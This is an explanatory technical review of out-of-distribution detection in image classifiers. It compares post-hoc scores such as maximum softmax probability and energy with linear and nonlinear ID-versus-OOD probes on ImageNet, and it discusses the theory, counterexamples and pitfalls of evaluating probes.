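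Newer scores often beat both maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score. Gursoy and Mansard tested four networks, and the average AUROC was 82.3% for MSP, 80.7% for energy and 87.1% for CADRef, which compares an image's features with those of its predicted class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on unfamiliar images found inside ImageNet's own validation set. Energy had an AUROC between 69% and 79%, depending on the classifier. Scores related to the Mahalanobis distance were the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network, but no combination of detector and classifier had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

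### The OOD Separability Probe

Long, Zhang and colleagues compared post-hoc scores with a linear probe on ImageNet in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, first posted in 2024 and since revised. They call the method, which is designed to check benchmarks, the OOD Separability Probe.

Long and colleagues froze a publicly available ResNet-50 and trained a separate linear probe for each OOD dataset. They trained each probe on half of the OOD images and an equal number of random ImageNet images, minimizing cross-entropy for ten epochs with mild weight decay. The whole procedure took about ten minutes per dataset on one GPU. They report the probe's AUROC as the OOD separability. They chose a linear probe because the classifier's own last layer is linear, so the result reflects the kind of differences that the model itself could use.

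For comparison, they computed ten post-hoc scores on the same network. The table gives the AUROC in percent for MSP, energy, the best of the ten scores on each dataset, and the probe:

| OOD data | MSP | Energy | Best of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | 80.2 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Textures | 82.5 | 88.7 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| iNaturalist | 88.3 | 90.6 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
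| OpenImage-O | 84.8 | 89.2 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.7 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 96.4 |

SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD datasets of new classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants. The last three datasets contain ImageNet's own classes under a covariate shift. ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs, ImageNet-C has corrupted images, and ImageNet-R has renditions such as drawings and sculptures.

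The probe has the highest AUROC on every dataset, but it leads the best score by only 1.9 points on iNaturalist, compared with 19.6 points on SSB-hard. Energy puts an SSB-hard image and an ImageNet image in the wrong order 27.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the probe. Under the Gaussian model used earlier to convert AUROC into error, and with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the probe's error would be about 10%, while energy's would be about 34% even at its best threshold.

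Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures too easy for comparing strong detectors. They recommend SSB-hard for further research because its images differ from ImageNet's in the feature space, and current scores miss most of this difference. A dataset with low separability would be a questionable benchmark, since its images may not differ from the ID data in any way the network has learned to represent.

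### The same comparison on a transformer

They repeated the experiment with ViT-B/16:

| OOD data | MSP | Energy | Best of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 68.9 | 59.0 | 72.7 | 96.3 |
| NINCO | 78.7 | 66.8 | 87.5 | 96.6 |
| Textures | 85.3 | 81.1 | 90.6 | 98.4 |
| iNaturalist | 88.0 | 79.0 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.6 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 57.7 | 54.5 | 59.1 | 62.4 |
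| ImageNet-C | 74.8 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 96.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.9 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 97.5 |

From ResNet-50 to the transformer, AUROC changed by at most about four points on any dataset for both the probe and MSP, but fell by 4 to 14 points for the energy score. On SSB-hard, the energy score's AUROC fell from 72.4% to 59.0%, while the probe's went from 96.8% to 96.3%. The transformer's features separate the SSB-hard images about as well as ResNet-50's, so worse features cannot explain the energy score's drop. It must come from the logits or from how the energy formula combines them.

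Gursoy and Mansard found almost the same fall. They averaged the near and far sets, and energy fell from 82.7% on ResNet-50 to 70.7% on ViT-B/16. Averaging the sets in the tables above the same way gives 82.7% and 70.8%. This agreement makes a coding error in either study unlikely. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because *CORE* used other weights for ViT-B/16 and found that energy and MSP performed almost equally.

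The best of the ten scores also changed with the network. On ResNet-50, SCALE, which prunes and rescales the features before computing the energy, had the highest AUROC on six of the eight datasets. On ViT-B/16, however, it reached only 55.2% on SSB-hard. A relative version of the Mahalanobis distance was best on five datasets with ViT-B/16 and on none with ResNet-50.

### Does the probe rank datasets by difficulty as the scores do?

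If separability measures how difficult a dataset is, datasets with a high probe AUROC should also have high MSP and energy AUROCs. Long and colleagues plot separability against the best detection result and find a positive relationship. Spearman's correlation makes this more precise by comparing two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ datasets without ties,

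$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. For MSP and the probe on ResNet-50, the squared differences add up to 26, so $\rho=1-156/504\approx0.69$. Calculated in this way from the published tables, the correlations with the probe are:

| Score and network | All eight datasets | Without ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
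| Energy, ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MSP, ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Energy, ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The probe agrees closely with both scores on ViT-B/16 and moderately on ResNet-50. ImageNet-V2 comes last in every ranking, which raises all four correlations. It contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, so it is a poor test of whether two methods agree about unfamiliar classes. With only eight datasets, a correlation below about 0.74 is not significant at the 5% level.

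Energy correlates more strongly with the probe than MSP does on ResNet-50, but less strongly on ViT-B/16. Its correlation on ViT-B/16 is still fairly high, even though its AUROC is low on every dataset. A score can therefore rank datasets by difficulty much as the probe does and still be a poor detector.

On ResNet-50, the probe differs most clearly from the post-hoc scores on the two near OOD sets. SSB-hard was harder than NINCO for all ten post-hoc scores but easier for the probe, which had an AUROC of 96.8% on SSB-hard and 93.6% on NINCO. Part of the reason may be that NINCO is much smaller, so training on half of it gives the probe fewer examples. When Long and colleagues reduced the training share from half of the OOD images to a tenth, the AUROC fell by 3.7 points on NINCO and by 1.4 on SSB-hard.

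The middle of the probe's ranking also depends on the method. With a tenth of the OOD images, SSB-hard, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-R were within 0.1 points of one another. With half, they were at 96.8%, 97.1% and 96.4%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised these figures to 98.6%, 98.4% and 98.1%, which put SSB-hard ahead of OpenImage-O, although Long and colleagues describe the two probes' rankings as identical. iNaturalist and Textures were always the easiest to separate, and ImageNet-V2 was always the hardest.

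Excluding ImageNet-V2, the probe's AUROC on ResNet-50 ranged from 93% to 100% across the datasets, while the energy score's AUROC ranged from 72% to 91%. Small differences in separability are therefore weak evidence about which of two datasets is harder.

### Why the comparison is unequal

Every probe in these tables is matched. For SSB-hard, the probe trains on half of the images and then ranks the other half, while MSP and energy use none of them for training. The probe's weights are also fitted separately to each dataset, while energy applies one fixed formula to all eight.

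The probe kept its advantage with fewer training examples. Trained on a tenth of NINCO, it had an AUROC of 89.9%, compared with 85.2% for the best post-hoc score. A fairer test would use mismatched probes, and the CIFAR results suggest how much the mismatch could matter. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Wang and colleagues report AUROCs of 74.8% for MSP and 72.2% for energy. On the labelled network of Du and colleagues, the matched probe reached 89.0% and the mismatched one 67.7%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a probe well ahead of MSP can fall behind it when trained on the wrong outliers.

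The "best of ten" column also has an advantage, though a smaller one, because picking the best score for each dataset requires test results, and therefore OOD labels. An engineer who chose SCALE for its results on ResNet-50 would have done worse with it on the transformer than with plain MSP.

An experiment on plant diseases shows how large the effect of OOD examples can be. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four diseases of apple leaves, as well as healthy leaves, and tested it on photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The AUROCs were:

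| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Energy, after fine-tuning on outliers | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Classifier with an extra "OOD" class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Switching from maximum softmax probability (MSP) to the energy score made almost no difference. Both scores were worse than chance on flowers, tending to rank them as more familiar than apple leaves. The last two methods trained on 1,600 outlier images from ImageNet-O. One used fine-tuning, which lowered the energy of leaf images and raised that of the outliers. The other added a sixth output for anything that was not an apple leaf.

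Shah treats the classifier with the extra class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it was trained on labelled OOD data. The energy detector was fine-tuned on the same outliers, so excluding only the classifier is not entirely consistent. Both methods changed the network's features, so neither is a linear probe, but they show that a comparison between detectors can depend mostly on which ones were trained on OOD examples. The outliers did not come from the test datasets, but apple leaves are so unlike most other images that training on almost any varied set of outliers may be enough.

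### What each method is for

MSP and energy score one image at a time, so they are mainly used to run a detector. A probe is mainly used to examine a representation or a benchmark, and its error describes a network and a pair of datasets. A probe can also run as a detector if the unfamiliar inputs are predictable. For a camera that sorts apple leaves, these inputs might mostly be soil, fingers and other plants, and its operators could photograph them and train a probe to distinguish them from apple leaves.

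| | MSP | Energy score | ID-versus-OOD probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The class probabilities of one image | The logits of one image | Frozen features of many images, labelled ID or OOD |
| Data needed beforehand | ID images, to set a threshold | ID images, to set a threshold | ID images and examples of the OOD data |
| Main assumption | The top class is less probable for unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images have higher energy | The OOD examples represent the OOD data of interest |
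| Output | A score for each image | A score for each image | An error rate or AUROC for a network and a pair of datasets |
| Main use | Running a detector | Running a detector | Auditing features or benchmarks |

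## Is the probe's result a ceiling for any detector?

The best ID-versus-OOD probe is a ceiling only for detectors that draw a flat boundary through the same features. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a curved function of the features, so it can do better than the probe, and in some simple examples it does. On ImageNet, however, every post-hoc score that Long and colleagues tested performed worse than the linear probe on all eight datasets. The main reasons are that some differences between ID and OOD features barely affect the logits, and that a detector without OOD examples cannot identify which of the remaining differences matter.

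### Differences that do not reach the logits

Long and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of unfamiliar data a trained classifier can detect at all. They started with a linear classifier and $k$ ID classes. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and the same variance in every direction. They define the Semantic Difference Space as the set of directions that combine differences between class means:

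$$\mathcal S=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The Semantic Difference Space has at most $k-1$ dimensions. The directions perpendicular to it form the Covariate Space. Suppose the classes are Ragdoll and Sphynx cats, and they differ on average only in the amount of fur. The Semantic Difference Space then contains only the fur direction, and ear shape belongs to the Covariate Space.

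Their Theorem 1 says that if the means of two Gaussian classes differ only in the Covariate Space, a classifier trained to convergence has the same output distribution for both. A Scottish Fold with as much fur as a Ragdoll would therefore get a Ragdoll's logits, despite its folded ears. Any score computed from those logits would have an AUROC of 50%, but a linear probe on the inputs could use the ears to tell the two breeds apart.

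The proof shows that training shrinks the classifier's weights on the Covariate Space to zero. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of class $i$ on a direction $j$ in that space, $p_i$ the predicted probability of the class, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. If the average predicted probability of every class stays at $1/k$ during training, the gradient of the loss is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,x_j)+\lambda W_{ij}.$$

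The second term always shrinks the weight. Long and colleagues assume that the first term never enlarges it, because a positive weight should make $p_i$ rise with $x_j$. But a positive weight doesn't always have that effect. If two classes have weights of 1 and 2 on $x_j$, raising $x_j$ lowers the probability of the class with weight 1.

The conclusion still holds if the classifier has an intercept without weight decay. In this model, an ID input's position in the Covariate Space is independent of its class and of its position in the Semantic Difference Space, so any weight on the Covariate Space only adds noise to the logits. Cross-entropy is convex, so replacing this noise with its average cannot raise the loss. The intercept can supply that average, and setting the weights on the Covariate Space to zero reduces the weight-decay penalty.

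The Gaussian assumption is more restrictive. If the features are correlated, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the useful directions are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)$, which can lie outside $\mathcal S$. A second theorem covers non-linear models, but it requires independent inputs and a constant slope within the region it analyses. Long and colleagues describe this theorem as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of deep networks.

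An experiment tested the linear theory on artificial data with four features. The four ID classes had means at $(\pm2,\pm2,2,2)$, so only the first two features belonged to the Semantic Difference Space. The experiment applied a fixed random rotation to all the data, trained a linear classifier, and compared the ID class at $(2,2,2,2)$ with several OOD classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The last column, calculated from the formula for two Gaussian clouds, is the AUROC that the best linear probe on the inputs would achieve.

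| OOD mean | MSP | Energy | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 51.4 | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 78.4 | 75.2 | 92.1 |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 79.5 | 73.7 | 100.0 |

MSP and energy performed at chance when the shift was only in the Covariate Space, even where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data barely overlapped. With a shift in the Semantic Difference Space, MSP, energy and a third score based on gradients had AUROCs of 73% to 80%. Adding a shift in the last two features made little difference to these AUROCs.

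### Merged and separate dog breeds

The theory predicts that the choice of ID classes determines which new classes a network can detect. Long and colleagues tested this with ImageNet's dogs. They trained one ResNet-50 to distinguish 100 breeds, and another on a single "dog" class that merged those breeds, along with 99 classes of other things. They then used 26 further breeds as OOD data and the original 100 breeds as ID data:

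| Score | AUROC, breeds merged | AUROC, breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |

When a network had not been trained to tell breeds apart, detectors could barely distinguish new breeds from familiar ones. The result held over nine training runs and, in a separate check, over three random choices of breeds. The nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the features directly, was also at chance, so the problem is probably not confined to the output layer. But distances can miss differences that a probe would find, so the features of new and familiar breeds may still differ.

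The network trained only on breeds also detected non-dog objects very well, with an AUROC of 97.8% using the energy score. Long and colleagues explain that such objects lack the breed features the network learned. In terms of the theory, a shift that no class label describes can still change the features that distinguish the classes.

An experiment on DomainNet, a collection of objects in several visual styles, shows the same effect for objects and styles. Energy detected new objects with an AUROC of 74.2% when the network had learned to classify objects, but only 51.7% when it had learned to classify styles from the same images. Results for new styles were less predictable. For the network trained on objects, MSP detected quick line drawings with an AUROC of 80.4% but clip art with only 53.0%. The network also recognised objects much better in clip art (61.7% accuracy) than in line drawings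 (14.5%), so clip art may have changed the features relevant to objects much less. The theory does not predict how far a new style will move those features.

### The residual that the predicted class does not use

*CORE* looks for the missing information in the features. If $z$ is an image's feature vector and $w$ is the weight vector of its predicted class, the method splits $z$ into two perpendicular parts:

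$$z_\parallel=\frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad z_\perp=z-z_\parallel$$

The predicted class's logit depends only on $z_\parallel$. For ID images of the same class, the residuals $z_\perp$ tend to point in a similar direction. The residual of an OOD image that receives the same label may point elsewhere. *CORE* therefore averages the residuals of each class's training images and computes the cosine between a test image's residual and the average for its predicted class. About 13 training images per class are enough. *CORE* then puts this cosine and the negative energy on a common scale and adds them to get the final score.

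Across five combinations of network and ID data, the average AUROC was 84.9% for *CORE* and 80.6% for energy alone, so a detector can recover some of the lost information without OOD examples. Splitting the features may not explain the improvement, because a version of the Mahalanobis distance that rescales each feature vector to length one reached 83.6% without the split.

The residual is perpendicular only to the weights of the predicted class, so it can still affect the logits of the other classes, and through them MSP and energy. But ResNet-50 has at least 1,048 independent feature directions that affect no logit, because it has 2,048 features and only 1,000 logits.

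ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so the weights of its 1,000 classes can cover every direction. If they do, the logits determine the features exactly, and a linear probe would work as well on the logits as on the features. Directions missing from the logits then cannot explain the gap on SSB-hard, the difficult set of new classes, where the probe on this network's features had an AUROC of 96.3% and MSP only 68.9%. The information may be present in the logits but lost when a fixed formula reduces them to one number.

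### Finding the direction without OOD examples

A detector that uses all the features still needs a suitable weight for each direction. To measure how much performance is lost when these weights are unknown, Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the directions for the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the principal components of the pooled ID and OOD features, which are the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average over four ImageNet networks. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD features.

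The best components depended on the OOD data. For a small transformer, the components chosen for one set of new ImageNet-like classes improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and plants.

The gap between a probe and a detector can be large even when the detector uses the exact ID distribution. Suppose 512 independent features all have variance 1, and OOD data shifts the mean by two standard deviations in one direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 92.1%. If every direction is equally likely, the best score that can be chosen in advance is the distance from the ID mean, with an AUROC of only about 53.5%. If the shift is known to lie in a particular 99-dimensional space, such as the Semantic Difference Space of 100 classes, the detector's AUROC rises to about 58%.

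A proposition in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) states that if ID and OOD data have the same covariance, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted to ID data depends on the size of the shift relative to the covariance, not on its direction. In the paper's experiments, on some datasets but not all, a supervised linear classifier had a much higher AUROC than detectors that used no OOD examples. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, its AUROC was 88.2%, compared with 59.5% for the best of three such detectors. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

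### When MSP beats every linear probe

An example shows that the probe is not a strict ceiling. Suppose a network has two features, and its four ID classes form tight clusters at $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. All OOD images lie very close to the origin, and the numbers of ID and OOD images are equal.

Any flat boundary that puts the origin on its OOD side leaves at most two of the four clusters on its ID side. The best linear probe therefore mislabels half of the ID images and no OOD images, for an error of 25%. Ranking images by any weighted sum of the two features does even worse, with an AUROC of exactly 50%, because the ID scores are spread symmetrically around the OOD scores.

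Now let the classifier's four logits be $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. These are linear functions of the features, and they classify the ID images perfectly. The resulting scores are:

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum $x_1+x_2$ | −3 or 3 | 0 |
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Energy | −3.1 | −1.4 |
| Distance to the nearest ID cluster | 0 | 3 |

MSP, energy and the distance all separate the two groups perfectly, although none uses OOD examples. At the origin, the classifier assigns all four classes the same probability. The softmax turns the four linear logits into a curved boundary around the origin, which no single linear score can reproduce.

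The example is less extreme with more features. Suppose ten tight ID clusters are equally far from one another in nine dimensions, with OOD data at their centre. A flat boundary can separate nine of the clusters from the OOD data, so the best linear probe has a balanced error of 5%. But in the direction the probe uses, those nine clusters are only a ninth as far from the OOD data as in the full space, so a little spread within the clusters can destroy the separation. MSP remains effective for much wider clusters.

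Real OOD features can resemble this example. In the breed experiment, Long and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, and most new breeds fell in the gaps between the familiar ones. Such a plot can distort distances, and a probe may find a difference in the many other dimensions of a real network, but curved boundaries are still worth testing.

### Probes with curved boundaries

Long and colleagues replaced the linear probe on ResNet-50 with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 2,048 units. This raised the AUROC on every OOD dataset, so the linear results were not the best possible with these features. The network made 56% fewer ranking errors than the linear probe on SSB-hard and 41% fewer on NINCO, where the AUROC rose from 93.6% to 96.2%. On ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of familiar classes, it made only 7% fewer errors, and the AUROC rose from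 66.5% to 68.9%.

In *Sparsity-Probe*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2021) make the general objection that linear probes miss any nonlinear separation. Their examples include two classes arranged as circles and two arranged as spirals. In each case, a smooth curve separates the classes completely, but a linear probe fails.

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) is one way to find such structure. It computes new features from the similarities between data points, so a flat boundary in the new space can correspond to a curved one in the original space. In the example with four clusters, a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by distance, gives a component that has one value at the origin and another at all four clusters. A threshold on that component separates the two groups perfectly.

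Ben-Shaul and Dekel warn that a kernel method with enough components makes linear separation trivial. A Gaussian kernel can separate any finite set of distinct points, even if their labels are random. An experimenter who uses kernel PCA therefore needs to choose the number of components without using the test images, then measure the error on those images.

### The ceiling for all detectors

For known distributions of ID and OOD features, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio:

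$$r(z)=\frac{p(z\mid\text{OOD})}{p(z\mid\text{ID})}$$

The ratio of the in-distribution density to the out-of-distribution density has the highest AUROC of any function of the features. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logarithm of this ratio is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the best linear probe achieves the same AUROC. In general the ratio can have any shape, and the linear probe's AUROC is only a lower bound on the highest AUROC achievable from the features.

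A trained probe can also fall short of the best linear probe because it learns from a limited number of examples. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for models that predict material properties, supervised probes had little success. Over 264 settings, the average AUROC was 54.3% for a linear probe and 54.2% for a small neural network. The benchmark also tested four families of detectors that use no OOD labels. One of these, distance-based methods, was the best of the five groups in 40% of settings.

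That result needs caution because *MOOD* represents each family by whichever of its detectors did best in that setting, which favours families with many detectors. The winning detectors were also barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 55.3% for the best distance-based method, so small random differences could decide many of the comparisons. Still, a researcher cannot treat a fitted probe as an upper limit without checking that it had enough data.

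The ceiling also applies only to detectors that use the same features. In one of Balachandran's tests, a Mahalanobis detector using a language model's ordinary features had an AUROC of 94.0% on news articles. The supervised linear classifier reached 91.8%, using 77 numbers that describe how those features respond when random noise disturbs the model. Those numbers evidently lack some of the information that separates the news articles from the ID data.

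### Do supervised classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a basic flaw that better formulas cannot fix. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but neither feature-based nor logit-based scores establish this. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the input's class.

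The extended version of the paper gives evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should be uncertain about them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, logit-based scores had an AUROC of just around 60%. The opposite error occurred on images of striped textures. Several classifiers were about as confident on these as on ImageNet, and the scores were close to chance.

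They also object to measuring a model's uncertainty about its own weights. That uncertainty disappears as the amount of ID data grows without limit, even though the model can still encounter unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this uncertainty less useful for detection.

The Oracle, their linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD data, also fell short of a perfect AUROC. They call the shortfall "irreducible error" and write that no detection method could reduce it. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest of their twelve models, the error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's.

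That claim is too strong for a linear oracle. The four-cluster example has an "irreducible error" of 50% by this definition, yet MSP makes no mistakes on it. The small neural network's gains on NINCO and SSB-hard suggest that a curved boundary would also remove part of the error on real images. Li and colleagues describe their oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector, which is more defensible.

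The other half of the argument, that the features contain information the post-hoc scores don't use, does not depend on the oracle being a strict ceiling. The oracle outperformed the best post-hoc score on all twelve models, and an oracle with a curved boundary could only widen that gap.

The probe's result can still be a useful guide to detector performance when the two tend to agree, even though they answer different questions. With ViT-B/16 and photographs of plants as OOD data, the best post-hoc score in Long and colleagues' comparison had an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 99.7% for the probe. Balachandran accepts that the gap exists and describes it as complementary to the separate problem of badly constructed benchmarks making detectors look worse than they are.

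Some detectors flag inputs to which a generative model assigns low probability density. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik discuss these detectors and argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled basis for detection. They propose a framework that unifies several likelihood-ratio methods by using a proxy for the OOD distribution. Li and colleagues also favour a ratio over density alone. In their one-feature example, ID data is centred at 0 and OOD data at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 85.5% for ranking by low ID density, which gives $-2$ and $2$ the same score.

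Using density alone amounts to assuming that OOD data is spread evenly over the whole space. A proxy for the OOD data replaces that assumption with a more specific one, but a poor proxy can cause detection errors, just as training a probe on the wrong outliers can.

### Can a detector learn from ID data alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. Roughly, they call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given only labelled ID data, approaches the lowest possible error as the data grows, for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They found a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several general settings. Long and colleagues present their own theory as complementary, since it concerns which shifts can affect a particular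 trained classifier.

One feature and two possible kinds of OOD data are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the ID data is centred at 0 and the OOD data at either 2 or $-2$, all normal with standard deviation 1. A detector designed for the case that occurs needs one threshold and has a balanced error of 15.9%. An algorithm that receives only ID data gets the same input in both cases, so it must use one rule for both. The best compromise flags values more than about 1.34 from zero, and its balanced error is 21.7%. No other rule has a lower average error over the two cases. More ID data cannot close the gap, because these figures already assume the exact ID distribution.

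Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable in some restricted settings. Restrictions help because they rule out some possible OOD distributions. In the example, an engineer who knows that the OOD data is centred at 2 can put the threshold at 1 and reach the 15.9% error without seeing any OOD examples.

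## What can make the probe's result misleading?

A probe can separate ID from OOD images for reasons unrelated to whether their classes are familiar. With enough weights, it can fit any labels, and it may detect that one set of images is more heavily compressed than the other. Its error can also be too high if it has too few examples to find a boundary that exists.

### More features than images

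Suppose an experimenter takes 500 photographs, labels each one "ID" or "OOD" by tossing a coin, and trains a linear probe on their 512 features. The probe can get all 500 right, although the labels mean nothing. Thomas Cover published the general result in 1965. Let $m$ be the number of features plus one for the intercept, and let $C(n,m)$ be the number of ways to label $n$ points so that a flat boundary separates the two labels. If the points have no accidental alignments, such as three on one line, then

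$$C(n,m)=2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable for at least one label of the new point. Both labels work if some boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, because a tiny shift of the boundary then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves one fewer free weight, so both labels work for $C(n,m-1)$ of the old labellings. This gives the rule $C(n+1,m)=C(n,m)+C(n,m-1)$, and the formula follows from it.

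With two features, a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't separate are those that give every two adjacent corners different labels.

The share of all labellings that are linearly separable, $C(n,m)/2^n$, equals the probability of getting fewer than $m$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin tosses. A linear probe with 512 features and an intercept ($m = 513$) can therefore fit every labelling of 513 images, half the labellings of 1,026 images, and fewer than one in a million labellings of 1,200 images.

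Du and colleagues' formula uses no held-out images, so with 512 features and 512 images it gives an error of zero for almost any labels. Their least-squares bound is also zero in this case. A probe fitted to labels assigned by coin toss will still be wrong about half the time on held-out images.

Even on real benchmarks, a probe can have too few training images for its training score to be meaningful. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a near-OOD set for ImageNet with 5,879 images. Long and colleagues trained a probe on a tenth of NINCO and an equal number of ImageNet images, which gave them about 1,180 training images for 2,048 features. With fewer images than features, a flat boundary could have fitted any labels, so a perfect training score would not have been evidence of separation. The AUROC of 89.9% on images outside the training set is informative, because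 training on random labels would have given about 50%.

### Wide layers and emergent separability

Cha and Lee (2025), in *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space*, found that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) points become linearly separable as a network's last layer gets wider. They trained two-layer networks on small artificial datasets with two input features and covered the input plane with a grid of points. They labelled grid points near the training data ID and the rest OOD, then fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's features. The separation became clearer as the layer grew from 16 to 256 units.

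They explain this by the greater freedom that more dimensions give, but that explanation covers two different effects. With a wider layer, the network can compute richer features, and the probe also has more weights. The toy plots cannot distinguish these effects because they show the classifier's output on the same grid it was fitted to. Holding out a whole region of the grid would be a stronger test than holding out scattered points, which would have close neighbours in the training set.

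The evidence is better for real images. Cha and Lee report an AUROC between 99.96% and 99.98% for separating house numbers from CIFAR images. Du and colleagues' matched probes reached almost the same AUROC on held-out images, so memorization cannot explain that separation.

Cha and Lee also propose a detector that compares one test image with 300 training images, usually from the class that the network predicts. Their ImageNet networks have more than 300 features, so by Cover's result a flat boundary can separate almost any test image from the training images, whether or not it is in-distribution. The detector therefore measures the width of the gap between the two sides rather than whether they can be separated. If $w$ is the smallest weight vector that scores one side at least 1 and the other at most −1, the measure is $1/\lVert w\rVert$. On near OOD data with a WideResNet-50, the detector's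 AUROC was 77.0%, compared with 75.8% for maximum softmax probability.

Distance from the boundary can also reveal differences between probes that make no mistakes. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, trained probes to tell whether a language model's prompt contained a retrieved document. For Llama 4 on trivia questions, the probe's accuracy was 100% both for relevant documents and for random documents, which had been retrieved for a different question. But the average distance from the boundary was 0.43 for the relevant documents and 0.71 for the random ones, which had moved the model's features further.

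Yeh and Li had only 200 questions per dataset, so they first reduced the features to 16 principal components. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Using fewer dimensions makes it harder for the probe to memorize the training data, but principal components are the directions in which the data varies most, and the ID–OOD difference may lie in other directions. If the reduction discards that difference, the probe's error rises to 50% even though the original features were separable. Weight decay is a milder way to limit memorization, because it discourages large weights but keeps every feature. With either method, the experimenter should choose the setting on validation images and use the test images only to measure the final error.

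### Too few examples

A held-out error can still be misleading, because a probe with many weights needs many examples to set them well. Suppose the ID and OOD features form two Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction and means $d$ apart. A simple probe uses the difference between the two average training vectors as its weights. With $n$ training images per group and $k$ features, noise in those averages tilts the boundary, and the probe performs roughly as if the distance were

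$$d_n=\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2+2k/n}}.$$

For $d=2$, the best possible AUROC is 92.1%. The trained probe reaches about:

| Training images per group | 512 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.3% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.9% | 92.1% |

If the 16 features keep the whole difference between the groups, as assumed in the last column, then with 100 images, reducing the 512 features to 16 recovers most of what the 512-feature probe loses.

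Long and colleagues varied the share of each OOD dataset that they used for training. The AUROCs on ResNet-50 features, in percent, include these:

| OOD data | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
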